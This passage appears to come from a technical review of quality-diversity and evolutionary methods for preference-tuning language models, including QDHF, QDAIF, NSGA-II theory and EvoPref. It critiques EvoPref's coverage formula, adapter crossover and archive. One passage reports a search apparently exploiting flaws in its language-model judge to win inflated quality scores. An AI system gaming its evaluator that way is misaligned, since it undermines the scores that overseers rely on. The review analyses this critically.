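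The tests used an arm with ten joints and a robot in a maze. The true descriptor was where the arm or robot ended up, and a program used it to answer the 1,000 questions for the arm and the 200 for the maze. The table gives QD scores on a grid over the true positions. "All" includes every solution found during the run, and "final" includes only those still in the archive at the end.

| Descriptor | Arm, all | Arm, final | Maze, all | Maze, final |
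|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| QDHF, judgements only at the start | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| Best result without judgements | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |

QDHF found nearly as many good and different solutions as a search that used the true descriptor, but its final archive kept far fewer of them. In the maze, the final archive was no better than those of the simpler methods. To get the full benefit, a developer would have to save every solution and sort them again with the true descriptor, which isn't possible when nobody knows it.

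These tests were also easier than they look, because in both the right descriptor was a simple linear combination of the inputs. For the arm, Ding and colleagues gave the method the sines and cosines of the cumulative joint angles, and the position of the tip is a weighted sum of those numbers. For the maze, they supplied the robot's position at every step, including the last. No equally convenient inputs exist for measuring how two written answers differ.

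DivHF had a harder task. It had to learn a descriptor from recordings of how simulated robots moved, when the true descriptor was the share of time that each foot touched the ground. Its queries also use three solutions, but the judge picks the most similar pair and the most different pair. Wang and colleagues then apply the Bradley-Terry model to similarities instead of rewards:

$$P\big[(x_1,x_2) \text{ is more alike than } (x_1,x_3)\big] = \sigma\big(\lambda(s_{12} - s_{13})\big)$$

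where $s_{12}$ is the similarity between the learned descriptors of solutions 1 and 2, and $\lambda$ controls how sharply the probability responds to differences in similarity.

After 25,000 queries, the learned descriptors identified both pairs correctly in 31% to 72% of the test triples, depending on the robot, compared with 17% for guessing and 17% to 37% for descriptors learned without judgements. But the search with the true descriptor had a QD score about 2.5 times as high as DivHF's on average. More accurate descriptors didn't always lead to better archives. For one robot, a simpler version of DivHF was 35% accurate, compared with 56% for the full method, yet its QD score was 60% higher.

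Ding and colleagues' image experiment had no true descriptor, so they used a model called DreamSim to judge similarity. They searched over the random inputs that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, turns into pictures, and measured fitness by how well each picture matched the prompt. The average DreamSim distance between images was 0.52, compared with 0.41 when they generated the same number of images at random and kept the best matches. Because DreamSim also supplied the similarity judgements, the increase is not independent evidence of variety. They therefore also surveyed people on a crowdworking site, without telling them which method had produced which set. For simple prompts, 67% of responses rated the QDHF set as more varied and 25% the other set, while 58% preferred the QDHF set and 32% the other.

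### A language model as the judge

QDAIF applies MAP-Elites to text. A language model is prompted with a few stored texts and writes another like them. A second model judges whether the new text is good and where it falls on an axis the researchers described in words, such as happy versus tragic endings. The judge's probabilities for the two labels determine which cell the text belongs in.

QDAIF generated opinions on eating vegetables and stories about a spy and a politician. After 2,000 steps, it had significantly higher QD scores than methods that sampled repeatedly from a fixed prompt or kept only the highest-quality texts. The language model supplied these scores, so six people, all co-authors or their colleagues, also rated a sample of texts without knowing which method produced them. Two people rated each text, giving 280 ratings.

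| Method | QD score from human ratings | Average quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.90 |
| Fixed prompt with three examples | 0.767 | 4.13 |
| Keeping only the highest-quality texts | 0.650 | 3.53 |
| Random search | 0.606 | 3.30 |

In the human ratings, QDAIF had almost no advantage over a fixed prompt, and optimising quality alone did worse than both. Each row covers only 15 texts, which is too few to rule out a difference between the top two methods, but the ratings give little support for the large gap in the language model's evaluations.

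A test with poems raises a similar doubt. The grid had 25 cells, one for each combination of five genres and five tones, and GPT-4 both wrote and judged the poems. QDAIF scored 130 out of a possible 250, compared with 76 for poems written without guidance. When the researchers told GPT-4 which genre and tone to aim for at each step, QDAIF did about as well as asking for a good poem in a randomly chosen genre and tone. If people can name the cells and the model can write what each one calls for, a developer may not need a search to fill the archive.

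### Do archives inherit the judges' blind spots?

If the judge overlooks a difference between texts, the descriptor will omit it, and the archive will count as fully covered even if its texts don't vary in that respect. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, when the axis was whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories concentrated on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted, which most writers would care about. The language model also overrated some texts. Its quality scores broadly tracked human ratings, but the relationship disappeared among texts it scored above 0.995, and the researchers suspect that the search was exploiting flaws in the judge's scoring.

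The language model did fairly well on the differences it was asked about. It agreed with a human rater on a text's category 73% of the time, as often as two human raters agreed with each other. When both raters chose the same clear category, the model agreed with them 95% of the time. In a smaller comparison, descriptors based on text embeddings did worse by human ratings than the language model's judgements, so removing the judge doesn't solve the problem. Methods without a judge pick out whatever varies most among the current solutions, which may be something nobody cares about.

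Ding and colleagues also tested the effect of mistaken judgements by reversing up to 20% of the answers in the arm experiment. QDHF still found more than the methods that used no judgements. But they reversed answers at random, and random errors tend to cancel out, whereas a blind spot shared by all the judges would push every answer in the same direction. The crowdworkers' ratings are better evidence that DreamSim captured differences people notice, though they can't show which differences were missing from both sets of images.

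Judges can also disagree about what makes things similar. Suppose 60% of an office thinks hot coffee is more like iced coffee than hot tea, because of the taste, while the other 40% thinks the opposite, because of the temperature. A descriptor fitted to the pooled answers will place hot coffee closer to iced coffee than to hot tea. The two coffees may then share a cell, in which case the archive will keep only one of them. This is the hidden context problem again, applied to similarity instead of reward. Wang and colleagues leave differences between people's preferences to future work.

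*Behavioral Diversity with Multiple Behavioral Distances* suggests a partial remedy from robotics. Researchers can average several measures of similarity instead of choosing one, or switch between them at random during the search, which takes less computation because only one is computed at a time. For the office, that would mean learning one descriptor from the people who care about taste and another from those who care about temperature. Averaging the two could still hide the minority's distinctions, so switching, or keeping a separate archive for each group, seems more promising. Either way, someone would first have to find out who belongs to which group.

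## What does theory prove about covering every mode?

Even when everyone agrees on which differences to measure, a search can miss some variants or lose ones it has already found. Runtime analysis studies these failures by proving how many evaluations an algorithm needs on average before its population covers the whole Pareto front of a simple artificial problem. In these results, a mode is a point on the front, meaning one combination of scores.

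### Two objectives

In OneMinMax, where the two objectives count the zeros and the ones in a string of length $n$, the front has $n+1$ points. If its population size $N$ is at least $4(n+1)$, NSGA-II finds them all in an expected number of evaluations that grows no faster than $N n \log n$. For strings of length 100, a population of 404 is enough. A population of $n+1$, or 101 in this example, has exactly one place for each point, but Zheng and Doerr prove that NSGA-II then takes exponential time and keeps missing a constant fraction of the front, because strings with the same scores take up some of the places.

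Other proofs compare NSGA-II with GSEMO, a simple algorithm that selects by dominance alone. GSEMO creates one offspring at a time, deletes every candidate that another dominates, and keeps one candidate for each remaining combination of scores. Dang, Opris and Sudholt (2024), in *Illustrating the Efficiency of Popular Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms Using Runtime Analysis*, designed a problem on which this rule fails. One objective counts ones and the other counts zeros, except that the string of all zeros scores $(n+1, n)$ and the string of all ones scores $(n, n+1)$, so each dominates every string except the other.

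If GSEMO finds the string of all zeros first, it deletes everything else and can then reach the string of all ones only by flipping every bit at once. Each bit flips with probability $1/n$, so this takes $n^n$ evaluations on average, or about $10^{26}$ for strings of length 20. NSGA-II moves the dominated strings to its second front instead of deleting them. The string with the most ones on that front has an infinite crowding distance, so it survives, and its descendants can gain ones a few at a time. If NSGA-II has room for at least four strings and forbids duplicates, the number of evaluations it needs grows no faster than $N n \log n$.

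Dang, Opris and Sudholt (2026) explain in *SPEA2+* that without the rule against duplicates, copies of the first optimum take over a small population, and the search again needs about $n^n$ evaluations. Two adapters with real-valued weights will almost never be exact copies, so the same rule would not stop near-copies from taking over.

How an algorithm measures diversity also affects whether it finds every optimum. SPEA2, another popular algorithm, measures how crowded a dominated candidate is by its distance to a single neighbour, such as the seventh nearest. If several offspring appear close together, SPEA2 can discard them all, including the only candidates approaching the missing optimum. In tests with strings of length 80 and populations of up to 50, SPEA2 found both optima in fewer than 10% of runs, while NSGA-II always did.

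Guo and colleagues base their case for EvoPref on *Why Dominance Is Not Enough* (2025), a related paper by the same three researchers. They say it proves that algorithms using dominance alone need exponential time on another artificial problem, while NSGA-II needs only quadratic time. They conclude that diversity mechanisms are essential for escaping preference collapse, which is a large step from a problem about strings of bits. *Why Popular MOEAs Are Popular* notes that the few earlier proofs of an advantage for popular algorithms used newly designed test problems, and sometimes algorithms with new additions.

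### Three or more objectives

EvoPref has three objectives, and with three or more, crowding distance can itself cause NSGA-II to lose modes. Zheng and Doerr illustrate this flaw with five candidates scored from 0 to 200 on four objectives, none of which dominates another.

| Candidate | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 | Objective 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 101 | 0 | 200 |
| B | 101 | 99 | 0 | 200 |
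| C | 0 | 200 | 99 | 101 |
| D | 0 | 200 | 101 | 99 |
| E | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A and B are nearly identical, as are C and D, so dropping A or C would lose little. E is the only balanced candidate. But NSGA-II computes crowding distance from each objective separately. E's nearest neighbours are A and B on the first two objectives, and C and D on the other two. E is always within one point of these neighbours, so its crowding distance is only 0.08. Every other candidate's is at least 3.9, so NSGA-II would remove E.

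This cannot happen with two objectives. If no candidate dominates another, ranking them from best to worst on one objective ranks them from worst to best on the other. Apart from ties, each candidate therefore has the same neighbours on both objectives.

The proof uses a simpler weakness. When many candidates have the same score on an objective, only the first and last of them in the sorted list can gain crowding distance from it. On an extended version of OneMinMax with $m$ objectives, at most $4n + 2m$ candidates can have a positive crowding distance. If $n = 40$ and $m = 4$, that is 168 candidates, but the front has 441 points. A population four times the size of the front produces a merged pool of 3,528 candidates. At least 3,360 of them have a crowding distance of zero, and NSGA-II removes 1,764 of these at random, so some points on the front lose all their copies.

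Zheng and Doerr prove that a population whose size is any fixed multiple of the front's size will almost certainly miss a constant fraction of the front for an exponentially long time. Recalculating the distances after each removal does not help, because removing a candidate with a distance of zero leaves the other distances unchanged. They prove the same for three objectives. They also suspected that NSGA-II would perform poorly on problems where some strings are not Pareto-optimal, and *Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem* (2024) confirmed this for one such problem with four or more objectives.

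Their experiments agree with the proof. With four objectives and 441 points, coverage rose at first and then levelled off below the full front. Even a population of 112,896 did not cover the whole front within 1,000 generations. With three objectives, parents and offspring together covered 291 of 441 points on average. GSEMO, which fails on the trap problem, covered the whole four-objective front after about 88,000 evaluations on average, so neither selection rule is better on every problem.

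Zheng, Gao and Doerr (2024), in *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II*, proposed a correction called truthful crowding distance. For each objective, the algorithm sorts the candidates from best to worst. It then finds the distance from each candidate to the closest one ranked above it, adding up the differences on all the objectives:

$$\mathrm{tCD}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\; \min_{y \text{ ranked above } x \text{ on } i}\;\; \sum_{a=1}^{m} \frac{|f_a(y) - f_a(x)|}{f_a^{\max} - f_a^{\min}}$$

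Here $f_a(x)$ is the score of candidate $x$ on objective $a$, and the denominator is the range of scores on that objective. A candidate that comes first on any objective has an infinite distance. In the example, E's distance rises from 0.08 to 8 because A and B, which differ from E by 100 points on two objectives, no longer count as close to it.

If several candidates have identical scores, exactly one of them has a positive truthful distance. A population large enough to hold one candidate for every point on the front therefore never loses a point on these test problems, and the algorithm covers the front in polynomial time. The correction adds about as much computing time as NSGA-II already spends sorting candidates into fronts. NSGA-III instead replaces crowding distance with a set of reference points. According to *A First Running Time Analysis of the Strength Pareto Evolutionary Algorithm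 2* (2024), it also keeps every point it finds on the extended OneMinMax problem if its population and number of reference points are large enough.

These theorems do not predict how much EvoPref will lose. Its population has only 32 adapters, and helpfulness scores from a reward model rarely tie, so few candidates would have a distance of exactly zero. Its archive can also store an adapter that the population drops. But the flaw in the five-candidate example doesn't depend on ties, so theory gives little reason to trust crowding distance with three objectives. Guo and colleagues' experiments suggest that it still works better than no diversity mechanism.

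### EvoPref's coverage formula

Guo and colleagues also offer a formula for how many modes EvoPref should find. If there are $k$ modes, here in the sense of basins, the expected number that the archive covers is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}] \;\ge\; k\left(1 - e^{-\mu T/(g^m c)}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the population size, $T$ is the number of generations, $g$ is the number of intervals into which the archive divides each of the $m$ objectives, and $c$ is the average number of archive cells per mode.

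The reasoning comes from the coupon collector's problem. If an album has 1,000 different stickers and each packet contains one chosen at random, the chance that a particular sticker is still missing after 1,600 packets is $(1 - 1/1000)^{1600}$, or about $e^{-1.6}$, so the collector should have about 80% of the stickers. In EvoPref, the stickers correspond to the archive's $10^3$ cells, and the packets to the $32 \times 50 = 1{,}600$ adapters evaluated during the run.

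Guo and colleagues set $c$ to about 4 and $k$ to about 50. They report that the formula predicts coverage of about 80%, consistent with the 82.4% they observed. But with $c = 4$, the exponent is $-1{,}600/4{,}000 = -0.4$, and the formula gives 33%. For $c$ between 3 and 5, the range they give, the result is between 27% and 41%. The formula gives 80% only if $c$ is left out.

It's also unclear why $c$ should divide the number of adapters. If a mode spans four cells and filling any one of them covers it, more cells make the mode easier to find, so $c$ should multiply the exponent. If all four must be filled, the probability of covering the mode is about $0.8^4$. The table compares the possibilities, assuming that each adapter is equally likely to land in any cell.

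| Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Formula as printed, with $c = 4$ | 33% |
| Formula without $c$ | 80% |
| Any one of a mode's four cells is enough | 99.8% |
| All four of a mode's cells are necessary | 41% |

Guo and colleagues state the formula as a lower bound, so observed coverage of 82% doesn't contradict a value of 33%. But it doesn't confirm the theory, because any coverage from 33% to 100% would satisfy the bound.

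Adapters also did not land evenly across the grid, contrary to the assumption. If they had, 1,600 adapters would have filled about 800 cells, but the final archives contained 187 on average. Guo and colleagues explain that many cells lie in regions that other solutions dominate. The adapters are not independent draws either. The first generation starts from small random changes to the same base model, and later adapters are likely to land near their parents because they are altered copies or blends of them.

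Uneven odds matter most for rare modes. A run of 1,600 adapters has an 80% chance of finding a mode that one adapter in 1,000 reaches, but a 15% chance of finding one that only one in 10,000 reaches. The minority preferences that the archive is supposed to protect may well be harder to reach in this way.

The formula also assumes that the archive never loses a mode it has found, but modes with similar scores compete for the same cell. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, basins may not be equal in size and initialisation may not be uniform. They describe the analysis as motivation rather than a formal guarantee.

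### Does one gradient run find only one mode?

Guo and colleagues also argue that an idealised gradient run converges to one mode, which would be 2% of about 50 modes. Yet in their experiments, DPO covers 67% of modes. The 2% is a share of basins, whereas the 67% is a share of prompt clusters. One model can answer questions from many clusters well, so a run that ends in one basin can still cover most clusters.

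Guo and colleagues count a set of solutions as collapsed if it covers fewer than 70% of the modes, so a gradient run that reaches only one of 50 modes collapses by assumption. On the experimental measure, the median result for ORPO, a gradient method that needs no reference model, covers exactly 70% and so does not count as collapsed. Even if the arithmetic were correct, matching 80% to 82.4% would mean comparing a share of basins with a share of prompt clusters.

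It is almost true by definition that one training run reaches only one basin, because the run ends with one setting of the weights. The resulting model may still satisfy more than one group, since a steerable model adapts its answers to the user.

Guo and colleagues say empirical evidence suggests that fine-tuning a language model typically converges to a single mode. They cite *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (Cui and Yao, 2024), a case study on Chinese Mixtral according to its subtitle. Adapting a model to another language is a different task from fitting it to conflicting preferences, so evidence from language adaptation would not establish how many preference modes a run reaches when fitting those preferences.

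Their own results fit another explanation at least as well, which is that the training objectives and data favour similar trade-offs wherever a run starts. They report that gradient methods cluster in a narrow region of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. If each run had settled at random in one of 50 basins with different trade-offs, the scores should have been scattered. Checking whether separate DPO runs fail on the same clusters of prompts would be a more direct test. If they do, the choice of basin is probably not what limits coverage.

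The comparison in the theory also allows gradient descent only one run. If each run landed in one of 50 equally likely modes, the coupon collector's reasoning would apply to gradient descent too. Fifty independent runs would cover 64% of the modes on average, and finding all of them would take about 225. That would take a lot of compute, but developers can vary the runs deliberately instead of relying on chance.

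### Are good solutions separated?

Research on mode connectivity complicates the idea that gradient descent gets trapped in one mode, which assumes that barriers of high loss separate the good solutions. Guo and colleagues cite two studies of this. Garipov and colleagues found that paths of high accuracy connect separate optima, and Frankle and colleagues found that networks with a shared initialisation can converge to minima connected by a straight line.

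A toy loss with two weights shows the difference between the two findings:

$$L(w_1, w_2) = (w_1^2 + w_2^2 - 1)^2$$

The loss is zero everywhere on a circle of radius one. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ are both optimal, and one can move between them along the circle without any increase in loss. The straight line between them passes through $(0, 0)$, where the loss is 1, so someone who looked only along that line would see two separate valleys.

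Connected solutions can still behave differently. Even with no barrier in the way, gradient descent would stop at the first part of the circle it reached, because moving further along the circle wouldn't lower the loss. Connectivity therefore doesn't show that one run covers several modes, but it does weaken the explanation that runs miss modes because they are trapped.

Guo and colleagues justify crossover by suggesting that their adapters may share a basin, in which case a blend of two good ones is likely to be good. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation of collapse, which relies on there being many basins. If the adapters share a basin, the archive's variety lies within that basin, and a gradient method with a different objective might reach the same solutions. If they lie in separate basins, gradient descent may have more trouble moving between them, but blends are more likely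 to be poor.

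## How is a population of language-model adapters evolved, and what does it produce?

Whether a blend of two good adapters is also good depends on whether they share a basin and on how the algorithm blends them. Each of EvoPref's other steps also affects which adapters the search can find and keep. In this section, "mode" means a trade-off between scores, except in the discussion of one model's answers to mathematics problems.

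### One generation of EvoPref

Guo and colleagues start from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with about 7 billion weights that already follows instructions. They create 32 adapters for it with small random weights. Each of the 50 generations then has five steps:

1. Draw 256 prompts at random from a dataset of human preferences, and have all 32 adapters answer them.
2. Score each adapter from 0 to 1 on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.
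3. Find the archive cell that matches the three scores. Store the adapter there if the cell is empty or if the adapter dominates the current occupant.
4. Sort the population by NSGA-II's fronts and crowding distances, and choose parents by binary tournament.
5. Make 32 new adapters by adding random noise to the parents' weights. With a probability of 30%, also blend the new adapter with one from the archive.

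A reward model scores helpfulness, and Llama Guard 3, a classifier that labels responses safe or unsafe, scores harmlessness. The honesty score is accuracy on a fixed set of 100 TruthfulQA questions. The search uses the prompts from the preference dataset but not people's choices between answers, so human preferences affect it only through the scoring models. All groups share one helpfulness score, even if they disagree about what is helpful.

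The search selected adapters only for their scores. The archive's 1,000 cells divide each score into ten intervals, and neither the archive nor the crowding distance uses the content of the answers. No objective rewards an adapter for behaving differently from the others. Guo and colleagues read 100 randomly sampled responses and noticed that some archive members were concise, some cautious and some thorough, but any such variety in style is a by-product of selecting for scores.

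The noise starts with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a rule of thumb called the one-fifth rule adjusts it every ten generations. If more than 20% of the new adapters improve on their parents, the steps are probably too small, so the algorithm multiplies the standard deviation by 1.2. If fewer than 20% improve, it multiplies it by about 0.95. The rule can act at most five times in 50 generations, so the standard deviation stays between about 0.008 and 0.025. It's unclear what counts as an improvement, because each adapter has three scores and its parent answered different prompts.

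### Blending two adapters

An adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product $BA$, where $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. The product's rank, which is the number of independent directions in which it can change the layer's output, is therefore at most 16. The average of two such products can have a rank of up to 32, which is too high for an adapter of this size. Guo and colleagues avoid this by averaging the factors separately:

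$$A' = \gamma A_1 + (1-\gamma)A_2, \qquad B' = \gamma B_1 + (1-\gamma)B_2$$

The algorithm draws $\gamma$ at random between 0.3 and 0.7. This keeps the rank at 16 or below, but multiplying out the child's update shows that it is not the average of the parents' updates:

$$B'A' = \gamma^2 B_1A_1 + (1-\gamma)^2 B_2A_2 + \gamma(1-\gamma)\,(B_1A_2 + B_2A_1)$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, each parent's update has a weight of only a quarter. The cross terms $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$, which combine factors that have never been used together, account for the remaining half.

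The result also depends on how each parent encodes its update. The parents $(B, A)$ and $(-B, -A)$ encode the same update, because the minus signs cancel. If they are blended at equal weights, both of the child's factors are zero, so the child is the base model. At $\gamma = 0.3$ or $0.7$, the child keeps 16% of the parents' shared update. Blending can also make an update too large. If the factors were single numbers, the parents $(2, 3)$ and $(6, 1)$ would both encode an update of 6, but their average, $(4, 2)$, would encode 8.

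Rearranging the formula shows when the problem matters:

$$B'A' = \gamma B_1A_1 + (1-\gamma)B_2A_2 - \gamma(1-\gamma)\,(B_1-B_2)(A_1-A_2)$$

The last term is the error. It is small when the parents have similar factors, as adapters with a recent common ancestor usually do. The error is large for unrelated parents with random factors of equal size. If these parents are weighted equally, the child's update is only about half the size of a parent's. EvoPref takes one parent from the archive to encourage variety, which makes dissimilar pairs more likely.

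Guo and colleagues cite research on model soups to support their operator. That research found that averaging the weights of fine-tuned models improves accuracy if the models share a basin. It averaged complete weights, so it is better evidence for averaging updates than for averaging factors. A developer could instead average the two updates and use singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into components ordered by size, to keep the 16 largest components. The result would not depend on how the parents were encoded. Removing crossover lowered EvoPref's coverage from 82.5% to 79.0%, so the operator seems to help, but Guo and colleagues did not compare it with this alternative.

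### Can mutation train this many weights?

Each adapter modifies two matrices in each of Mistral's 32 layers, one measuring 4,096 by 4,096 and the other 4,096 by 1,024. The number of trainable weights is therefore

$$32 \times 16 \times \big[(4096+4096) + (4096+1024)\big] = 6{,}815{,}744$$

Each run evaluates 1,600 adapters, or about one for every 4,260 weights. Measuring the effect of each weight separately would take 6.8 million evaluations for a single step, whereas backpropagation computes all the derivatives of a training loss together.

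Random changes can nevertheless train a large model, as Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. An evolution strategy makes $N$ copies of one model, adds different random noise $\varepsilon_n$ to each, measures their rewards, and then moves the original model:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model's weights after $t$ iterations, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $Z_n$ is the number of standard deviations by which copy $n$'s reward is above or below the average. The update thus moves the weights towards noise that gave above-average rewards and away from noise that gave below-average ones. Using only 30 copies per iteration, Qiu and colleagues trained every weight in models of up to 8 billion weights. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, 500 iterations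 raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-weight Qwen-2.5 model from 31.2% to 66.8%. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a gradient method that compares several answers to the same prompt, reached at most 54.2%.

Another experiment trained a model to give shorter answers, a task closer to preference training. The evolution strategy earned about the same reward as GRPO (0.919 compared with 0.911) with about half the KL divergence from the original model, even though it had no KL penalty. But the training set contained two prompts and the test set eight, so the result shows little about how the method would handle varied preferences.

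The experiment only partly supports EvoPref, because an evolution strategy and a genetic algorithm use noise differently. An evolution strategy combines the scores of all the perturbed copies to estimate one good direction, and it ends with one model. EvoPref, a genetic algorithm, selects parents and passes on all their noise, including the parts that didn't help. If the score were a linear function of the weights and measured without error, the cosine with the direction of steepest improvement would be about 2.7 times as large for the average of 30 perturbations, weighted by score, as for the best single perturbation. The evolution strategy also tested many more perturbed models than EvoPref, at 15,000 per run.

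Qiu and colleagues cite earlier genetic algorithms that are more like EvoPref. Some gave encouraging results on networks with up to about 4 million weights, but one that fine-tuned about 9.5 million weights of a language encoder did worse than Adam, a standard gradient method. EvoPref's 6.8 million weights fall between these two sizes.

Starting from a working model makes the search easier. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, note that random changes to a robot controller's weights almost never produce rewarding behaviour, so they search over the 50 numbers that steer a pretrained controller, using 200,000 evaluations per run. EvoPref's adapters also modify a pretrained model, so a slightly mutated adapter will usually still answer sensibly. Good scores may therefore come mostly from the base model, and Guo and colleagues do not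 report the base model's own results. However, the random control in their ablation did worse than EvoPref on all four measures, which suggests that selection helped.

### Later tests of evolution strategies

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with GRPO on two small models and four tasks. GRPO did better in seven of the eight cases, usually by 3 or 4 points. The table compares their Countdown accuracies with those of Qiu and colleagues, who tried two GRPO settings; the table uses the better one.

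| Model | Study | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The second study reports the best accuracy during training, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, GRPO's results changed far more between the studies than the evolution strategy's did, so a weak GRPO baseline probably explains much of the evolution strategy's original advantage. The finding that evolution strategies can train these models has held up better than the finding that they outperform gradient-based methods.

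Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found a more even contest in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. On a 4-billion-weight model, an evolution strategy with 300 iterations beat GRPO on all four tasks, and with 100 iterations it won on three. But it moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far. Most of this movement was a random walk through directions that barely affect the task, for which they derive a squared distance of $\alpha^2 dT/N$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $T$ the number of iterations. With their settings, 100 iterations should move the model by

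$$\sqrt{0.00075^2 \times (4\times 10^9) \times 100/30} \approx 86.6$$

They measured 87.3. So nearly all the distance travelled was noise, and the model learned the task anyway.

EvoPref's adapters inherit all their parents' noise, and each update is the product of two noisy factors. By a similar calculation, if the starting weights were negligible and there were no crossover, the random part of an update would grow in proportion to the number of mutations, so it would be about 49 times as large after 49 mutations as after one. Crossover between distant relatives would shrink it. Guo and colleagues do not report how large the updates became.

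Hoy and colleagues also blended the model trained by GRPO with the one trained by the evolution strategy. Accuracy did not collapse at any proportion they tried, so the two methods had ended in the same basin. This is only one comparison, on tasks with checkable answers, but it does not support the idea that evolution reaches basins that gradient descent cannot.

Some evidence suggests that evolution strategies preserve more variety within a single model. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave both methods the same amount of computation. They measured accuracy on a single attempt and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. The second measure rewards a model for keeping several ways of solving a problem, so "mode" here means a kind of answer. The table gives averages over six benchmarks after training on school mathematics.

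| Model | Training | One attempt | Best of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 44.1% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | evolution strategy | 45.9% | 80.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | none | 60.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GRPO | 61.0% | 81.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | evolution strategy | 59.6% | 83.1% |

On the smaller model, the evolution strategy improved both measures. On the 7-billion-weight model, about the size of EvoPref's, it preserved the original variety but did not improve single-attempt accuracy. Part of the strategy's advantage over GRPO may therefore come from changing the model's behaviour less. Ba and colleagues also tried the two methods in sequence. On a harder set of mathematics problems, an evolution strategy followed by GRPO had the highest best-of-32 score, 79.2%, and kept most of GRPO's single-attempt gain.

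The studies report different side effects. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and found that its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by about 10% from its best level. After training on four tasks in turn, Hoy and colleagues saw a drop of 3.7 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but a gain of 2.2 points on following instructions. Ba and colleagues found that performance on other tasks mostly held up, and attribute the earlier losses to overfitting on small training sets. The other two studies used 200 examples per task, which fits that explanation. EvoPref draws new prompts in every generation, so it should be less prone to overfitting them, although its 100 honesty questions never change.

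### Lucky scores in the archive

Drawing new prompts each generation introduces a different problem. All 32 adapters in a generation answer the same prompts, so their scores are comparable, but the archive also compares adapters from different generations, which answered different prompts. An adapter that happened to get an easy batch keeps its high score, and a later adapter must dominate it to replace it, even if the later adapter's batch was harder.

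Suppose 20 adapters would each give safe answers to 90% of all possible prompts. On a sample of 256, the measured share has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 20 scores would average about 93.5%. The cells are wide enough that many such errors don't change an adapter's cell, but errors near a boundary can. An adapter with a true rate of 89% has about a 30% chance of scoring above 90% and being placed in the next cell.

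Using the same 100 honesty questions throughout avoids differences between batches, but a search through 1,600 adapters can still favour ones that happen to suit those questions. Retesting all archive members on one new set of prompts and questions would be a simple remedy. It would add about 12% to the number of evaluations, and the published procedure does not include it.

### What the final archive contains

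Guo and colleagues sort the adapters in the final archives (187 on average, with a standard deviation of 23) into three groups.

| Group | Share of archive | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness-dominant | 34% | helpfulness above 0.82, harmlessness from 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Safety-dominant | 28% | harmlessness above 0.90 |
| Balanced | 38% | competitive on all three scores, with no extreme specialisation |

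The first group is too large for its stated ranges. It would have about 64 adapters, each in its own cell, but its helpfulness and harmlessness ranges each cover only two of the grid's intervals. Even if honesty varied across all ten intervals, there would be room for only 2 × 2 × 10 = 40 adapters. The stated ranges may be approximate, or some cells may hold more than one adapter, contrary to the archive's rule.

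An archive of 187 adapters may also contain fewer than 187 modes. If users could only distinguish between a helpful, a cautious and a balanced assistant, there would be three modes, and three adapters might serve those users as well as 187.

Guo and colleagues report a correlation of −0.67 between helpfulness and harmlessness, which they take as confirmation that the two sometimes conflict. Honesty had a correlation of −0.31 with helpfulness and 0.18 with harmlessness. If they calculated these figures from the archive, selection could have produced some of the negative correlation. Removing dominated adapters removes those that are poor on every score, so the remaining ones tend to be good on one score and worse on another, even if the scores were unrelated to begin with. Correlations among all 1,600 adapters would be more informative.

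### Choosing an adapter for a user

A developer can choose an adapter by setting a minimum for one score and maximising another. Guo and colleagues chose EvoPref-Best this way, taking the adapter with the highest harmlessness score among those with acceptable helpfulness. Keeping the whole archive is also practical. At two bytes per weight, each adapter takes up about 14 megabytes, so 187 of them need about 2.5 gigabytes, and they can share one copy of the base model.

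Guo and colleagues also suggest choosing adapters by context, with cautious ones for sensitive questions and more direct ones for harmless questions. They do not describe or test a system that makes this choice. If such a system misclassified a dangerous request disguised as a harmless one, it would send the request to one of the least cautious adapters.

The scores don't help much when people differ in taste. Someone who wants tea suggestions can't find the right adapter from its helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty scores. The developer would have to show the person answers from several adapters and ask which they prefer. Choosing is easier in robotics. Bendib and colleagues point out that a robot with a damaged leg can use an archive to find a gait that avoids that leg, and it is soon obvious whether a gait works. A person might need many conversations to discover which assistant suits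 them.

### Merging a population into one model

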